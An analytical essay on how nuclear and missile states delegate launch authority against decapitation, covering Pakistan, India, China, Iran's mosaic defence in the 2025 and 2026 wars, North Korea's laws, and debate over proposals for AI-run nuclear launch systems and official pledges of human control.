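India's conventional army is stronger than Pakistan's, so Pakistan's nuclear weapons are meant to deter an invasion as well as a nuclear attack. Its Nasr missile has a range of only 70 kilometres, according to The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026). Khalid Kidwai, the general who long ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, said the missile would "pour cold water on Cold Start", an Indian plan for a fast, limited invasion (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2016). With that range, it has to be placed close to the fighting. Indian troops could overrun it or cut its link to headquarters before anyone at headquarters had decided to fire.

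Narang thinks Pakistan deals with this by loosening control of its nuclear weapons as war approaches. In peacetime it keeps them in storage, partly disassembled and tightly controlled, because India is very unlikely to attack without a preceding crisis. If the Indian army mobilised at the border, Pakistan would probably assemble the Nasr missiles and prepare to move them toward the front. After that, a battery would officially still need an order to fire, but there might be few or no physical controls to stop it from firing without one. Narang warns that Pakistan could then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a battery and no contact with headquarters would have to judge for himself whether the state was about to fall.

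Pakistani officials have denied planning to delegate launch authority. Kidwai said in October 2006, about five years before Pakistan first tested Nasr, that "no delegation of authority concerning nuclear weapons is planned", according to *Security of Pakistani nuclear weapons*. His statement is compatible with Narang's account, which concerns the ability to fire, since headquarters could keep all the authority and still lose physical control of a battery once it left the depot.

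Narang presents his view of Pakistan as a hypothesis, and the public evidence makes a firmer claim difficult. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) notes that the government publishes no regular account of its doctrine, and that most details come from retired officials giving their own views. One of them, the retired brigadier Feroz Khan, has suggested that units with battlefield nuclear weapons must be able to fire them if communications fail.

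The threat to Pakistan's command is real. Narang cites B. S. Nagal, a former commander of India's nuclear forces, as suggesting that India would try to block Pakistan's communications in a war. But Pakistan would have a reason to release Nasr early even if its leaders were safe, because the missiles themselves might not survive. Pakistan may now be reducing the pressure to release them early. After India's strikes in May 2025, called Operation Sindoor, raised fears of nuclear war, Pakistan formed an Army Rocket Force Command, which The Week expects to leave more room for fighting without nuclear weapons.

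### India and China keep authority at the centre

India has less need to launch quickly because it is the stronger side in a conventional war with Pakistan, and it originally planned, as China does, to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. A state with that plan doesn't need to give officers at the front the ability to fire, and Narang argues that such states accept some risk of failing to retaliate in return for a lower risk of unauthorised use. He is less sure about India's current practice. India might now prepare to strike Pakistan's long-range weapons first, which would mean readying its own forces sooner. It may also keep tight control of its land-based missiles until the last moment while giving submarine crews the ability to launch as soon as they put to sea.

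China is the clearest case of refusal. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the danger of war with the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s led China's leaders to spend heavily on command posts where they could survive and keep control of the armed forces. Yet Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, finds no evidence that they ever pre-delegated launch authority in case an attack killed them.

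Since 1967 China's top military body, the Central Military Commission, has commanded the missile force directly, bypassing the regional commands that run other forces. China stores its warheads away from the missiles, in a depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province. The warheads leave only when the commission and the Politburo raise the alert level. China probably has coded locks by now, which would make this separation unnecessary as a safeguard, but it still stores them apart, even though this makes the force easier to destroy in a first strike. Cunningham concludes that Chinese leaders have chosen strict control over survivability whenever they have had to choose between the two.

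Retaliation then depends on whether both the weapons and the chain of command survive the attack. Sensors would first have to confirm nuclear explosions on Chinese soil. Missile units train to live underground for long periods on rationed food and water, and once an alert begins, extra command posts get their own staff. Headquarters could send an order by radio, cable, fibre-optic line or satellite, including straight to a launch company. If every link failed, officers could carry the order to the missile units in person. Narang writes that China rehearses fitting warheads to missiles under the conditions that would follow a nuclear attack.

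These measures give a surviving leader many ways to deliver an order, but they don't help if no leader survives. Accounts differ on how many people an attacker would have to kill to achieve that. Cunningham says the top members of both the commission and the Politburo authorise any use. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, says only the commission's chairman, who also leads the Communist Party, has this authority. If Singer is right, China has accepted a severe decapitation risk, unless it has a succession plan that outsiders don't know about.

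China may have pre-delegated launch authority. The Washington Times (2019) published a response to Cunningham arguing that the mainstream view of Chinese command is "almost certainly wrong", because China uses disinformation to hide its war plans. That is a fair objection to any claim about pre-delegation, since a sealed order in a safe would leave no trace. It is weaker against her account of the warheads, because moving and storing them takes depots, specialised units and exercises, which are harder to fake for decades.

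Cunningham thinks submarines may lead Chinese leaders to consider pre-delegation, because China cannot send an officer to hand an order to a submerged crew, and a submarine on patrol would probably carry its missiles with warheads already fitted. On land, better warning satellites could lead them toward launch on warning instead, which some military texts have raised. Other Chinese strategists object that launch on warning may break the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and that it would leave very little room for error if there were a false alarm.

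### What explains the difference

Feaver, who named the always/never dilemma, has emphasised how quickly a state must use its weapons to avoid losing them and how much its political leaders trust the officers who hold them. A third explanation is that a state whose weapons will survive an attack can wait and keep control. Narang argues that the timing of delegation depends on what the weapons are for, with states that threaten to use them first on a battlefield delegating early and states that only want to retaliate delegating late.

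Israel and South Africa fit neither group in Narang's account, because they hoped to use their weapons mainly to get help from the United States. During the 1973 war, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly ordered a check of the nuclear forces so the Americans would notice. South Africa had six bombs and considered testing one during a war it was losing. Either plan might have needed only a few technicians and perhaps a pilot, so neither country had much reason to hand weapons to the wider military.

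The table scores how well each explanation predicts what the other five states did.

| | Time pressure | Trust in officers | Survivable forces | Purpose of the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Poor: dispersed missiles could wait | Poor: Saddam trusted almost nobody | Poor: it delegated although many missiles survived | Fair: the authority began only after an attack |
| Britain | Poor: its submarines are in no hurry | Good | Poor: it has a hidden force and still wrote letters | Poor: it plans to retaliate, but crews can always fire |
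| Pakistan | Good | Good: the army controls the weapons anyway | Good | Good |
| India | Good | Unclear | Good on land | Good at first, now unclear |
| China | Good | Good | Fair: it keeps control at survivability's expense | Good |

All four explanations fit Pakistan well, but this is weaker evidence for them than it seems. Narang admits that outsiders, himself included, have often inferred a state's command arrangements from its strategy, so a match between the two is partly circular. The trust explanation fits because the army controls the weapons, with what a column in Pakistan's Daily Times calls "absolute authority", so civilians give up no power when a general delegates to a brigadier.

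The explanations are weakest for Iraq and Britain, the two states that planned most explicitly for the destruction of their capitals. This is probably because the explanations mostly concern who can fire while a government still exists. Once the government is gone, there may be no hurry to fire. Survivable weapons then make advance orders more useful, because there are still weapons to fire. Distrust also matters less, since a disloyal officer can't threaten a dead leader. Fear of decapitation therefore looks like a cause of delegation in its own right, but China shows that a state can fear it strongly and spend its money on bunkers instead of delegating.

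## Iran and North Korea plan for the loss of their leaders, 2022 to 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of a joint war on Iran, American and Israeli strikes killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its senior commanders. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but it had missiles and drones, and its officers had instructions for fighting on without orders from Tehran. Unlike the nuclear cases, the war therefore provides evidence of how forces with delegated authority behave after a successful decapitation strike.

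North Korea has nuclear weapons and has never suffered a strike on its leadership. It has published more about its plans for responding to one than most nuclear states have, but the wording leaves open what would happen.

### The mosaic defence

Alongside its regular army, Iran has the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which answers directly to the supreme leader and controls most of the long-range missiles. In 2005 the Guards announced a doctrine called the "mosaic defence". General Mohammad Ali Jafari, who designed it and led the Guards from 2007 to 2019, divided their command into 31 cells that could work alone if an enemy destroyed the others, according to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*. Each province has one cell. According to the Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026), each cell has its own intelligence, weapons stockpile and command system, and can call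 up the Basij, a volunteer militia.

The Guards got the idea largely from watching other governments lose wars. In a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guards for an American group opposed to Iran's government, traces it to the collapse of Iraq's forces during the 2003 invasion. Iranian planners had seen that a highly centralised state could fall within weeks once an attacker reached its leaders. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) adds an older lesson from Iran's war with Iraq in the 1980s, when launch crews became more effective once they no longer needed senior officers' approval.

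Fear of decapitation was only one motive for the doctrine. Carvalho and Rego note that the full doctrine applies to a land invasion, in which local fighters would ambush supply lines in the mountains and cities. Aarabi says a province under attack was also supposed to "sustain the regime's authority and rule", which means keeping Iranians from revolting while the capital was out of contact.

This matters for judging what happened in 2026, because ambushing a supply convoy takes little coordination with the next province. Firing missiles at Israel takes a lot. Israel has several layers of missile defence, and an attacker needs many missiles to arrive together to get past them. Suppose that a defence can stop 50 missiles at once. A hundred missiles fired together would get 50 through, while ten units firing ten each on different days would get none through. (The numbers are invented.)

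### The failure of June 2025

The doctrine was twenty years old when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, but it did not prevent a breakdown of command. On 13 June Israeli strikes destroyed the command bunker of the Guards' Aerospace Force, which fires the missiles, and killed senior commanders, according to *Iran Update, September 30, 2025* (2025) by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Iran retaliated that night, later than it had intended. Carvalho and Rego write that its salvos became less coordinated and less effective over the twelve days of the war. They think the deaths of commanders contributed to this, along with the loss of launchers and radars.

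Afterwards Iran worked on succession. An Iranian official said in September 2025 that the Interior Ministry had named successors for its own posts, down to provincial governors, as part of a wider decision. The Supreme National Security Council denied having met on the subject. The institute thought the council had probably pursued such planning anyway, and later accounts support that. Reza Talaeinik, a deputy defence minister, said on television in March 2026 that each figure in the command structure had named successors spanning three ranks. According to Reuters, the Guards had also delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack.

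The successors were to replace commanders who died, while the Guards' "general instructions" were for commanders who were alive but could not contact Tehran. CAPSS India (2026), a defence research centre in Delhi, says the provincial commands had "pre-delegated authority" to act on these instructions. It reports that analysts compare the arrangement to the German army's tradition of giving subordinates a goal and letting them choose how to reach it. Iran has not published the instructions, so outsiders don't know which targets they allowed, or how long a commander had to be out of contact before he could act on them.

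### What the units did after 28 February

The first day's strikes killed the defence minister, the chief of the Armed Forces General Staff and the head of the Guards, as well as Khamenei. Iranian media soon confirmed the deaths of the General Staff's heads of planning and of logistics. If only the top leaders had held authority, Iran would probably have struggled to respond at all.

Iran responded quickly. Mohammad Akraminia, a spokesman for the regular army, claimed in August that it had done so within two hours, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 26, 2026* (2026). He was promoting a new doctrine of "rapid response", so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. But Iran certainly fired heavily that day, as Israel's public alerts indicated at least 20 missile barrages.

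Over the next 24 hours, the alerts indicated only four. The Institute for the Study of War, which made this count on 1 March, attributed the fall mainly to strikes on launchers and storage sites, but thought damage to the command system might also have contributed. Both were happening at once, so it's impossible to tell from the fall alone how much of it came from the loss of commanders.

The figures for Israel also leave out most of what Iran was firing. By 1 March the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain had together reported intercepting 969 drones and 307 ballistic missiles. Drones reach the Gulf states from Iran much sooner than they reach Israel, and crews can launch them in small numbers without losing much of their effect. Iranian forces kept up attacks that need little coordination but did worse at those that need a lot, roughly as one would expect from units working alone. But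 the loss of missile launchers would also have pushed them toward using drones.

Some signs of poor coordination were more direct. On the first day, Israel intercepted a single drone that did not seem timed to arrive with any of the missiles. Unnamed sources told media opposed to the Iranian government that orders were not getting through and some officers had stopped reporting to their bases for fear of being bombed. These reports are weak evidence, since the outlets had every reason to describe the armed forces as collapsing.

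### "Not our choice"

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, gave the best-known description of the delegated forces. On 1 March he told Al Jazeera that military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were acting on general instructions received in advance. He said a drone attack on Oman was "not our choice". The Soufan Center reports that he blamed the attack on a mistake by autonomous units that the government could not reach directly.

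Foreign ministers rarely admit during a war that their government does not control its own forces. The admission was also convenient, because Oman had hosted talks between Iran and the United States the year before and Iran had good reason to avoid a quarrel with it. The same day, Araghchi wrote on X that bombing the capital had "no impact on our ability to conduct war", and credited the mosaic defence. With these two statements, he told Oman that nobody in Tehran had ordered the attack on it, and the United States that killing people in Tehran would not stop the attacks.

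His account is still good evidence that the instructions existed, because Reuters' sources close to the Guards independently described delegation before the war. It is much weaker evidence that an isolated unit chose the target in Oman. A navigation error could also explain what happened, as could a deliberate attack that the government later found embarrassing.

Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile in its border region on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport on 5 March. The head of Iran's armed forces issued unusually direct denials of both attacks, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*. Araghchi, by contrast, had accepted that Iranian units hit Oman but disowned the decision. If the missile was Iranian and the denial was sincere, the armed forces'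 new leadership did not know that its own units had fired at a NATO country.

A government under attack has no good way to tell these possibilities apart. The always/never dilemma does not quite capture this drawback of delegation. A centrally controlled state can order its forces not to attack a neighbour, and it can apologise believably if one of them does. Once it has said publicly that its units choose their own targets, its assurances are less credible, and the neighbour has more reason to strike the launchers itself.

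Aarabi thought that increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets in the Gulf might mean the command structure was starting to break down. Reuters added that the attacks might instead be deliberate, meant to show that attacking Iran had been a mistake. Later evidence somewhat supports the second explanation.

### Whether delegation kept Iran fighting

Many analysts credit the mosaic defence with Iran's survival in the war. Antonio Giustozzi of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said in BBC News' *How the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps has tightened its grip on Iran* (2026) that regional commanders acted without waiting for orders from superiors killed in the first bombings. Carvalho and Rego argue that Iran's command broke down in the first war, in 2025, because the doctrine existed mainly on paper, and held in the second because Iran had put it into effect.

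Other changes between June 2025 and the 2026 war could each have produced Iran's quicker and longer response without any delegation. The attack of June 2025 surprised Iran, while the American build-up in early 2026 gave it time to prepare, as Carvalho and Rego themselves point out. Iran had also replenished its missile stock, which the Israeli military put at about 2,500 when the 2026 war began. It had named successors, and this time it attacked nearby states as well as Israel.

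Iran had also kept firing in June 2025. Carvalho and Rego count twelve waves of attacks in that war, the last minutes before the fighting stopped. So continued fire after the death of commanders is not by itself a sign that the mosaic defence was working.

Others explain Iran's resilience by the depth of its institutions. Yeganeh (2026), in *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime*, draws on the political scientist Robert Pape, who argued that armed forces are too large and scattered for any government to direct a modern war in detail from the top, however centralised its politics. Lower commanders therefore always have some freedom to act. Orders from the top can be short and travel by several routes. On this account, Iran survived mainly because it could replace the leaders who were killed. A March brief from The Soufan Center (2026) similarly describes a "deep bench" of subordinates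 who let Iran widen its list of targets even as it lost more leaders.

Considerable evidence also indicates that someone in the centre was still in charge. Ahmad Vahidi took over the Guards as soon as his predecessor died, and a security official close to the Guards told Reuters that Vahidi attended every high-ranking meeting. Khamenei had reportedly also chosen Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament and a former Guards commander, to lead the armed forces as his deputy if the United States attacked. By the time of the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* (2026), the Guards had consolidated so much control over Iranian decision-making that the officials negotiating with Washington could not settle Iran's position themselves.

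In April, media opposed to the government reported that President Masoud Pezeshkian had accused Vahidi and Ali Abdollahi Aliabadi, who ran the wartime headquarters, of escalating the attacks on the Gulf states "unilaterally" and leading Iran into catastrophe. If the report is accurate, at least some of the strikes that had looked like the work of isolated provincial units were the policy of two men in the capital. The president would then have lost control of the war to other senior leaders, which is a different problem from local commanders acting alone.

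Analysts disagree about what the barrages showed. Giustozzi saw them as evidence that units were acting without their superiors. Sascha Bruchmann, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, told RFE/RL that they implied the command system was "still functioning". Robert Tollast, a colleague of Giustozzi's, partly reconciled these views in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026). He thought local commanders had a good sense of what to do without orders but still needed some kind of command network. Missile crews might have used field telephones, messengers or a military fibre-optic system, since an enemy could intercept radios and mobile phones.

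Delegation probably mattered most in the first hours and days, when replacements were taking over and contact was at its worst. It explains the speed of Iran's first response better than it explains the following months, when Iran had a working leadership again. Even in those first days, it did more to keep Iran shooting than to make the shooting effective. Colin Clarke, who directs the Soufan Center, told RFE/RL that decentralised units are harder to find and destroy but have less impact because they never reach "critical mass".

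Iran's leaders apparently also saw coordination as their weak point. In August 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei, who had succeeded his father on 8 March, told Aliabadi to finish merging the General Staff and the wartime headquarters, which his father had separated in 2016. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026) interprets the merger as a lesson of both wars, meant to speed up decisions and make the Guards and the regular army work together. The merger suggests that delegation had not solved Iran's problem, but Iran does not seem to have withdrawn the provincial commanders' authority. A state can sensibly want a fast central command while its leaders are alive and a delegated one in case they die.

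### The reports of October 2026

On 23 October the Russian state broadcaster RT relayed a claim that Iran had gone further. According to *Voennaya Khronika*, a Russian Telegram channel, Iran's leadership had ordered wider powers for the Guards' regional commanders if they lost contact with central command. The commanders had supposedly also received lists of American military, political and economic sites in the Middle East to attack in response.

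The channel attributed this to information that had "appeared" on 21 and 22 October, without naming a source. The claim is unconfirmed but plausible, since it only modestly extends what Araghchi had announced in March. The main change would be the lists. A general instruction to hit back leaves the choice of target to the commander, which can go badly, as the attack on Oman showed. A list narrows the choice and may prevent some mistakes. But if it includes embassies or oil terminals, a provincial officer cut off from superiors could widen the war by acting on a decision made weeks earlier.

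RT's headline called the arrangement Iran's version of the Soviet "Dead Hand", but the article describes authority spread among regional commands and reports no confirmed mechanism for automatic retaliation in the Iranian doctrine. The condition for acting is lost contact, which happens easily in a country under heavy bombing. That condition is closer to the one in Eisenhower's instructions than to Perimeter's, which also required signs of a nuclear explosion.

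A public order followed on 31 October, but it was not confirmation. Mojtaba Khamenei's office announced that he had told the country's top three commanders to meet any renewed American or Israeli attack with "an immediate and effective response, without geographical limitations". *Iran's supreme leader orders "maximum" response to any U.S. attack* (Ravid, 2026) reports that he also told them to update the "target bank" so that every kind of enemy asset would be within reach.

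Both stories involve target lists and rapid retaliation, but Khamenei announced his policy of wide retaliation to the chief of the General Staff and the heads of the army and the Guards, who would run it from headquarters. Neither Ravid's account nor Silverman (2026), *Khamenei orders Iran military response "without geographical limitations"*, mentions regional commanders or what they should do if they lose contact with Tehran. An instruction to keep a central target list up to date does not distribute that list to the 31 provinces.

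The order did raise the question of whether Mojtaba Khamenei was exercising command himself. An Israeli strike wounded him on the first day of the war, and by the end of October he had issued only written statements and nobody had seen or heard him in public. The Institute for the Study of War said in August that it could not confirm that he had personally made the appointments announced in his name. If others were using his authority to issue orders, an officer in the provinces would find that hard to detect, because a written order looks the same whoever wrote it.

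### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea's parliament adopted its law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. The law gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons and provides for a command body, appointed by him, to assist him. If an attack endangers the command and control system, the law requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately", in the state news agency's English translation, under an operational plan decided in advance. The targets include the place the attack came from and the enemy's command.

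The trigger is far broader than Perimeter's. Read literally, it requires only that the command system be in danger, so a few conventional missiles aimed at a headquarters could be enough, even if Kim were alive and in contact. Another article permits nuclear use if a nuclear or conventional attack on the leadership has begun or seems imminent.

The law does not specify who decides that the command system is in danger, which makes the word "automatically" hard to interpret. It could mean that sensors detect an attack and a computer sends the launch order, or that officers have standing orders to launch without waiting for Kim. People often use the word in the second sense, as when they say that a vice president automatically becomes president.

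The law more likely refers to standing orders than to an automatic launch system. It mentions a plan decided in advance, the kind a military staff writes for officers to carry out, and does not mention sensors or computers. *Quick Take* (2026), from 38 North, an American publication that specialises in North Korea, treats the law as an example of devolved authority, alongside similar wartime arrangements for conventional forces. The text does not rule out an automatic system, and the plan is secret, but the wording alone is not evidence that North Korea has built a dead hand.

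A vague threat may also suit Kim better than a precise one, because an enemy planning to kill him has to allow for an automatic retaliatory strike, whatever his officers would actually do.

### Article 89 of the 2026 constitution

North Korea's automatic strike was already more than three and a half years old when South Korea's government released the text of a revised North Korean constitution on 5 May 2026. It therefore predated Khamenei's death, ten weeks before the release, though some press reports then presented it as a new measure. The constitution instead contained Article 89, which confirms Kim's command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority for a nuclear counterstrike to a body called the Nuclear Forces Command.

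38 North thinks even this very probably changed nothing in practice. It believes the article put into the constitution, in broad terms, plans that had most likely existed for years and that the 2022 law had already written down. But the article and the law differ in ways that matter for a decapitation strike.

| | Law of 2022 | Article 89 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | An attack endangers the command system | Kim decides to delegate |
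| Who then acts | The clause doesn't say | The Nuclear Forces Command |
| Is a strike compulsory? | Yes, as written | No, Kim may delegate but need not |

Article 89 is more cautious than the 2022 clause, but if a missile killed Kim without warning before he had delegated anything, it would give the Nuclear Forces Command no authority. Soviet leaders had the same problem with Perimeter. Kim could avoid it by delegating in peacetime, but nobody outside North Korea knows whether he has. The 2022 clause would cover a surprise attack without any action from him, so the two provisions may be meant to work together.

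The same constitution concentrated power in Kim's hands in most other respects. Parliament can no longer remove him as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the government's highest decision-making body, and between its sessions he can dismiss the premier and other senior officials. This is less contradictory than it sounds. The more a state depends on one man, the more an enemy gains by killing him, and the more that man needs a credible plan for retaliation after his death. The Nuclear Forces Command also appears to be subordinate to the commission that Kim chairs, so he would be delegating to people he already controls. (38 North cautions that the ruling party's current charter is not available, which makes it hard to know how the party and the government share power.)

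### What fear of decapitation explains

The order of events in Iran fits the idea that fear of decapitation leads to delegation. The Guards saw Iraq's government collapse in 2003 and announced the mosaic defence two years later. After Israel killed their commanders in June 2025, they named successors and gave lower ranks more authority. But the doctrine also served to resist an invasion and hold down unrest at home, and Iran might have adopted much of it for those reasons alone. The changes between June 2025 and February 2026 are better evidence, because no invasion had taken place and the strikes had just shown how vulnerable the command was to losing its leaders.

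North Korea passed its law in 2022, before Khamenei was killed, so his killing cannot have caused it. The constitutional text released in May came after the killing, but it most likely combined amendments going back to 2021, and too little time had passed to infer much from the date. Fear of decapitation is still the best explanation for the 2022 clause, which is explicitly about attacks on command. South Korea has said publicly since 2016 that it would strike the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack, so Kim already had reason to fear one.

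Iran's doctrine was public, but it did not deter the United States and Israel from killing its leader. According to the Soufan Center, Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, both expressed surprise that the government did not then collapse, and their intelligence services had apparently misjudged how vulnerable it was. A publicly known fallback can fail to deter if the attacker doesn't believe in it or thinks he can bear the consequences. North Korea's fallback would use nuclear weapons, so an attacker is much less likely to think he could bear them.

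As far as outsiders know, both states chose people rather than AI to take command if their leaders were lost. Iran relied on provincial officers and named successors, and North Korea's constitution provides for a command staffed by Kim's appointees. A mistake would be far more dangerous in North Korea. When Iranian units hit the wrong country, Foreign Minister Araghchi could disown the attack in a television interview, and the war went on much as before. A North Korean officer who wrongly concluded that the command system was in danger could start a nuclear war, and disowning the attack afterward would not help.

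## Proposals for AI launch authority and official promises against it, 2019 to 2026

Iran and North Korea both chose people as fallback commanders. The best-known argument for using a machine instead appeared in August 2019. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) suggested that the United States might need an automated nuclear response system based on AI. Both men were American deterrence specialists writing in a personal capacity. Adam Lowther directed research at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. No government has publicly taken up the idea. Several have since promised to keep humans in control, though their wording would still allow some versions of it.

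### A machine to beat the clock

Lowther and McGiffin start from the premise that American presidents have less and less time to decide how to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, and missiles cut this to half an hour or less. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might hit six minutes after launch. They also worry that an enemy might first use stealthy, low-flying cruise missiles that evade radar to knock out parts of the command system. Even a president who was alive and in contact with the forces could run out of time to decide.

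They considered three other options and found drawbacks in each. The United States could prepare to absorb a surprise attack, for instance by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways, but would then have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, which they called antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that their leaders had as little time to respond as the president, and hope that the shared danger led to arms control. They thought this approach had produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but that it would fail if even one power, such as China, refused to take part.

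Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option was an AI system. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. The AI would detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it, and direct the forces to carry it out. The AI alone would therefore determine whether an attack was under way, and it would exercise some of the president's authority by choosing the response. Lowther and McGiffin stressed that this went further than the Soviet Perimeter system, because the AI would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat".

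The title is therefore misleading. A dead hand acts only after it loses contact with the leadership, and the article doesn't require this of the AI. Field (2019) noted in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the AI wouldn't necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion either. The proposal is closer to launch on warning with the president's decision made in advance. A state could want an AI that takes over only after its leaders are dead and still think this design reckless.

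Fear of decapitation plays a fairly small part in Lowther and McGiffin's argument. They mention decapitation as one drawback of absorbing a first strike. They also suggest that the Soviet Union had little reason to fear it, because American doctrine signalled that the United States would not directly target Soviet leaders. That is hard to reconcile with President Carter's 1980 directive that planners prepare attacks on the Soviet political control system.

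They were also less sure than the title suggests. They expected a "narrow" system with limited tasks to be easier to build than one that learns, because nobody can practise nuclear war repeatedly, the way a computer practises the board game Go. At one point they wrote that AI was perhaps best suited to assisting humans, and that this would relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". They ended by saying that shrinking decision time concerned them most, more than whether the United States built the AI system.

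### Submarines and other replies

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, argued that the new Russian weapons had changed little. Over a long route, the Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more warning, even if nobody can tell exactly where it will land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens ports but can't reach an air base in Nebraska. O'Brien acknowledged that submarines could fire cruise missiles at Washington, but said the United States had lived with this danger for decades, partly by spreading its leaders among several fixed and mobile sites.

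He is convincing about the long-range weapons but less so about the cruise missiles, because an old danger can still be unsolved, and a short-range missile aimed at the president is the case that matters for decapitation.

More importantly, speed matters much less to a state whose submarines will survive an attack. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that a country with a secure second strike can probably tolerate losing some warning time, because it can always retaliate later. He therefore doubted that the United States would build an AI launch system.

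Lowther and McGiffin point out that a second strike means there has already been a first. But their system would also fire only after a first strike had begun, with the enemy's missiles already in the air, so it might save American missiles in their silos but not American cities. It could protect the cities only by deterring the attack. For it to deter an attack that the submarines would not, the enemy would have to be willing to accept retaliation from the submarines but not a faster launch from the silos as well, and such an enemy is hard to imagine.

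However, submarines guarantee only that weapons survive, and somebody still has to order their use. O'Brien proposed mobile command posts, backup communications, and in-flight refuelling to keep the president's aircraft in the air for longer. He added that the United States could send its submarines to sea with a letter of last resort, as Britain does. American submarine missiles have coded locks, though, so a letter would be useless without the codes, and a crew that carried the codes could fire without anyone's permission. But a human commander would at least open the letter, and could wait for days before doing so.

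O'Brien also doubted that a machine could tell what was happening. An enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and destroy many of them once it began. A Go program always has the position of every stone, whereas a nuclear commander might not know which satellites still worked. O'Brien suggested that a system tolerant enough to ignore misleading signals might be no better than people at recognising a real attack, even though it would have been built to do that better.

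Horowitz also pointed out that no state has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so engineers would have to train a warning system entirely on simulated data. AI has improved so much since 2019 that general doubts about its ability to handle ambiguous information are now much less convincing. But there are still no real attacks to train on, and a better model can't recover data from a satellite that the enemy has destroyed.

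O'Brien saw military uses for AI. He described how American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* in 1962, first loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that connected them in time would have been invaluable to the officers planning to invade the island. He concluded that AI should inform human decisions but never make them. Several governments have since publicly taken roughly the same position.

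### What governments have promised

In a joint statement at a 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" makes the promise unusually broad, because it covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader as well as the order that goes out. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the same wording, but only as French and British policy.

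On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This promise included China, which had not joined the 2022 statement, but it was narrower. It covers only the decision itself, so an AI could supply all the evidence for a launch without breaking it.

Both promises are political statements with no legal force and no provision for inspections. Biden left office two months after making his. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the American analysts Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step, of a kind they had argued for in 2024. They judge overall progress since then to be modest and think much work remains.

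The United States has also put the principle into law. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The act binds only the American government, but a new president cannot drop it simply by announcing a different policy. Congressional committees can also question officials about it under oath, which makes it easier to check than a joint statement with China. However, it sets no penalty for ignoring the policy. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023 would have had more force, because it denied federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

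### The United Nations votes and Russia

Mexico brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025. Its resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that AI in these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Mexico's delegate tried to make the resolution easy to accept by telling the disarmament committee that it proposed no new mechanism or process and would cost nothing (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

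Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution is not legally binding.

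Three of the opponents, the United States, Britain and France, had promised human control in 2022. They said the text failed to reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. Pakistan objected that it overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them. RSIS suspects that the nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. If so, the votes are poor evidence that these governments want AI to launch nuclear weapons, and more likely show that they don't want other states to define human control for them or ask how they maintain it.

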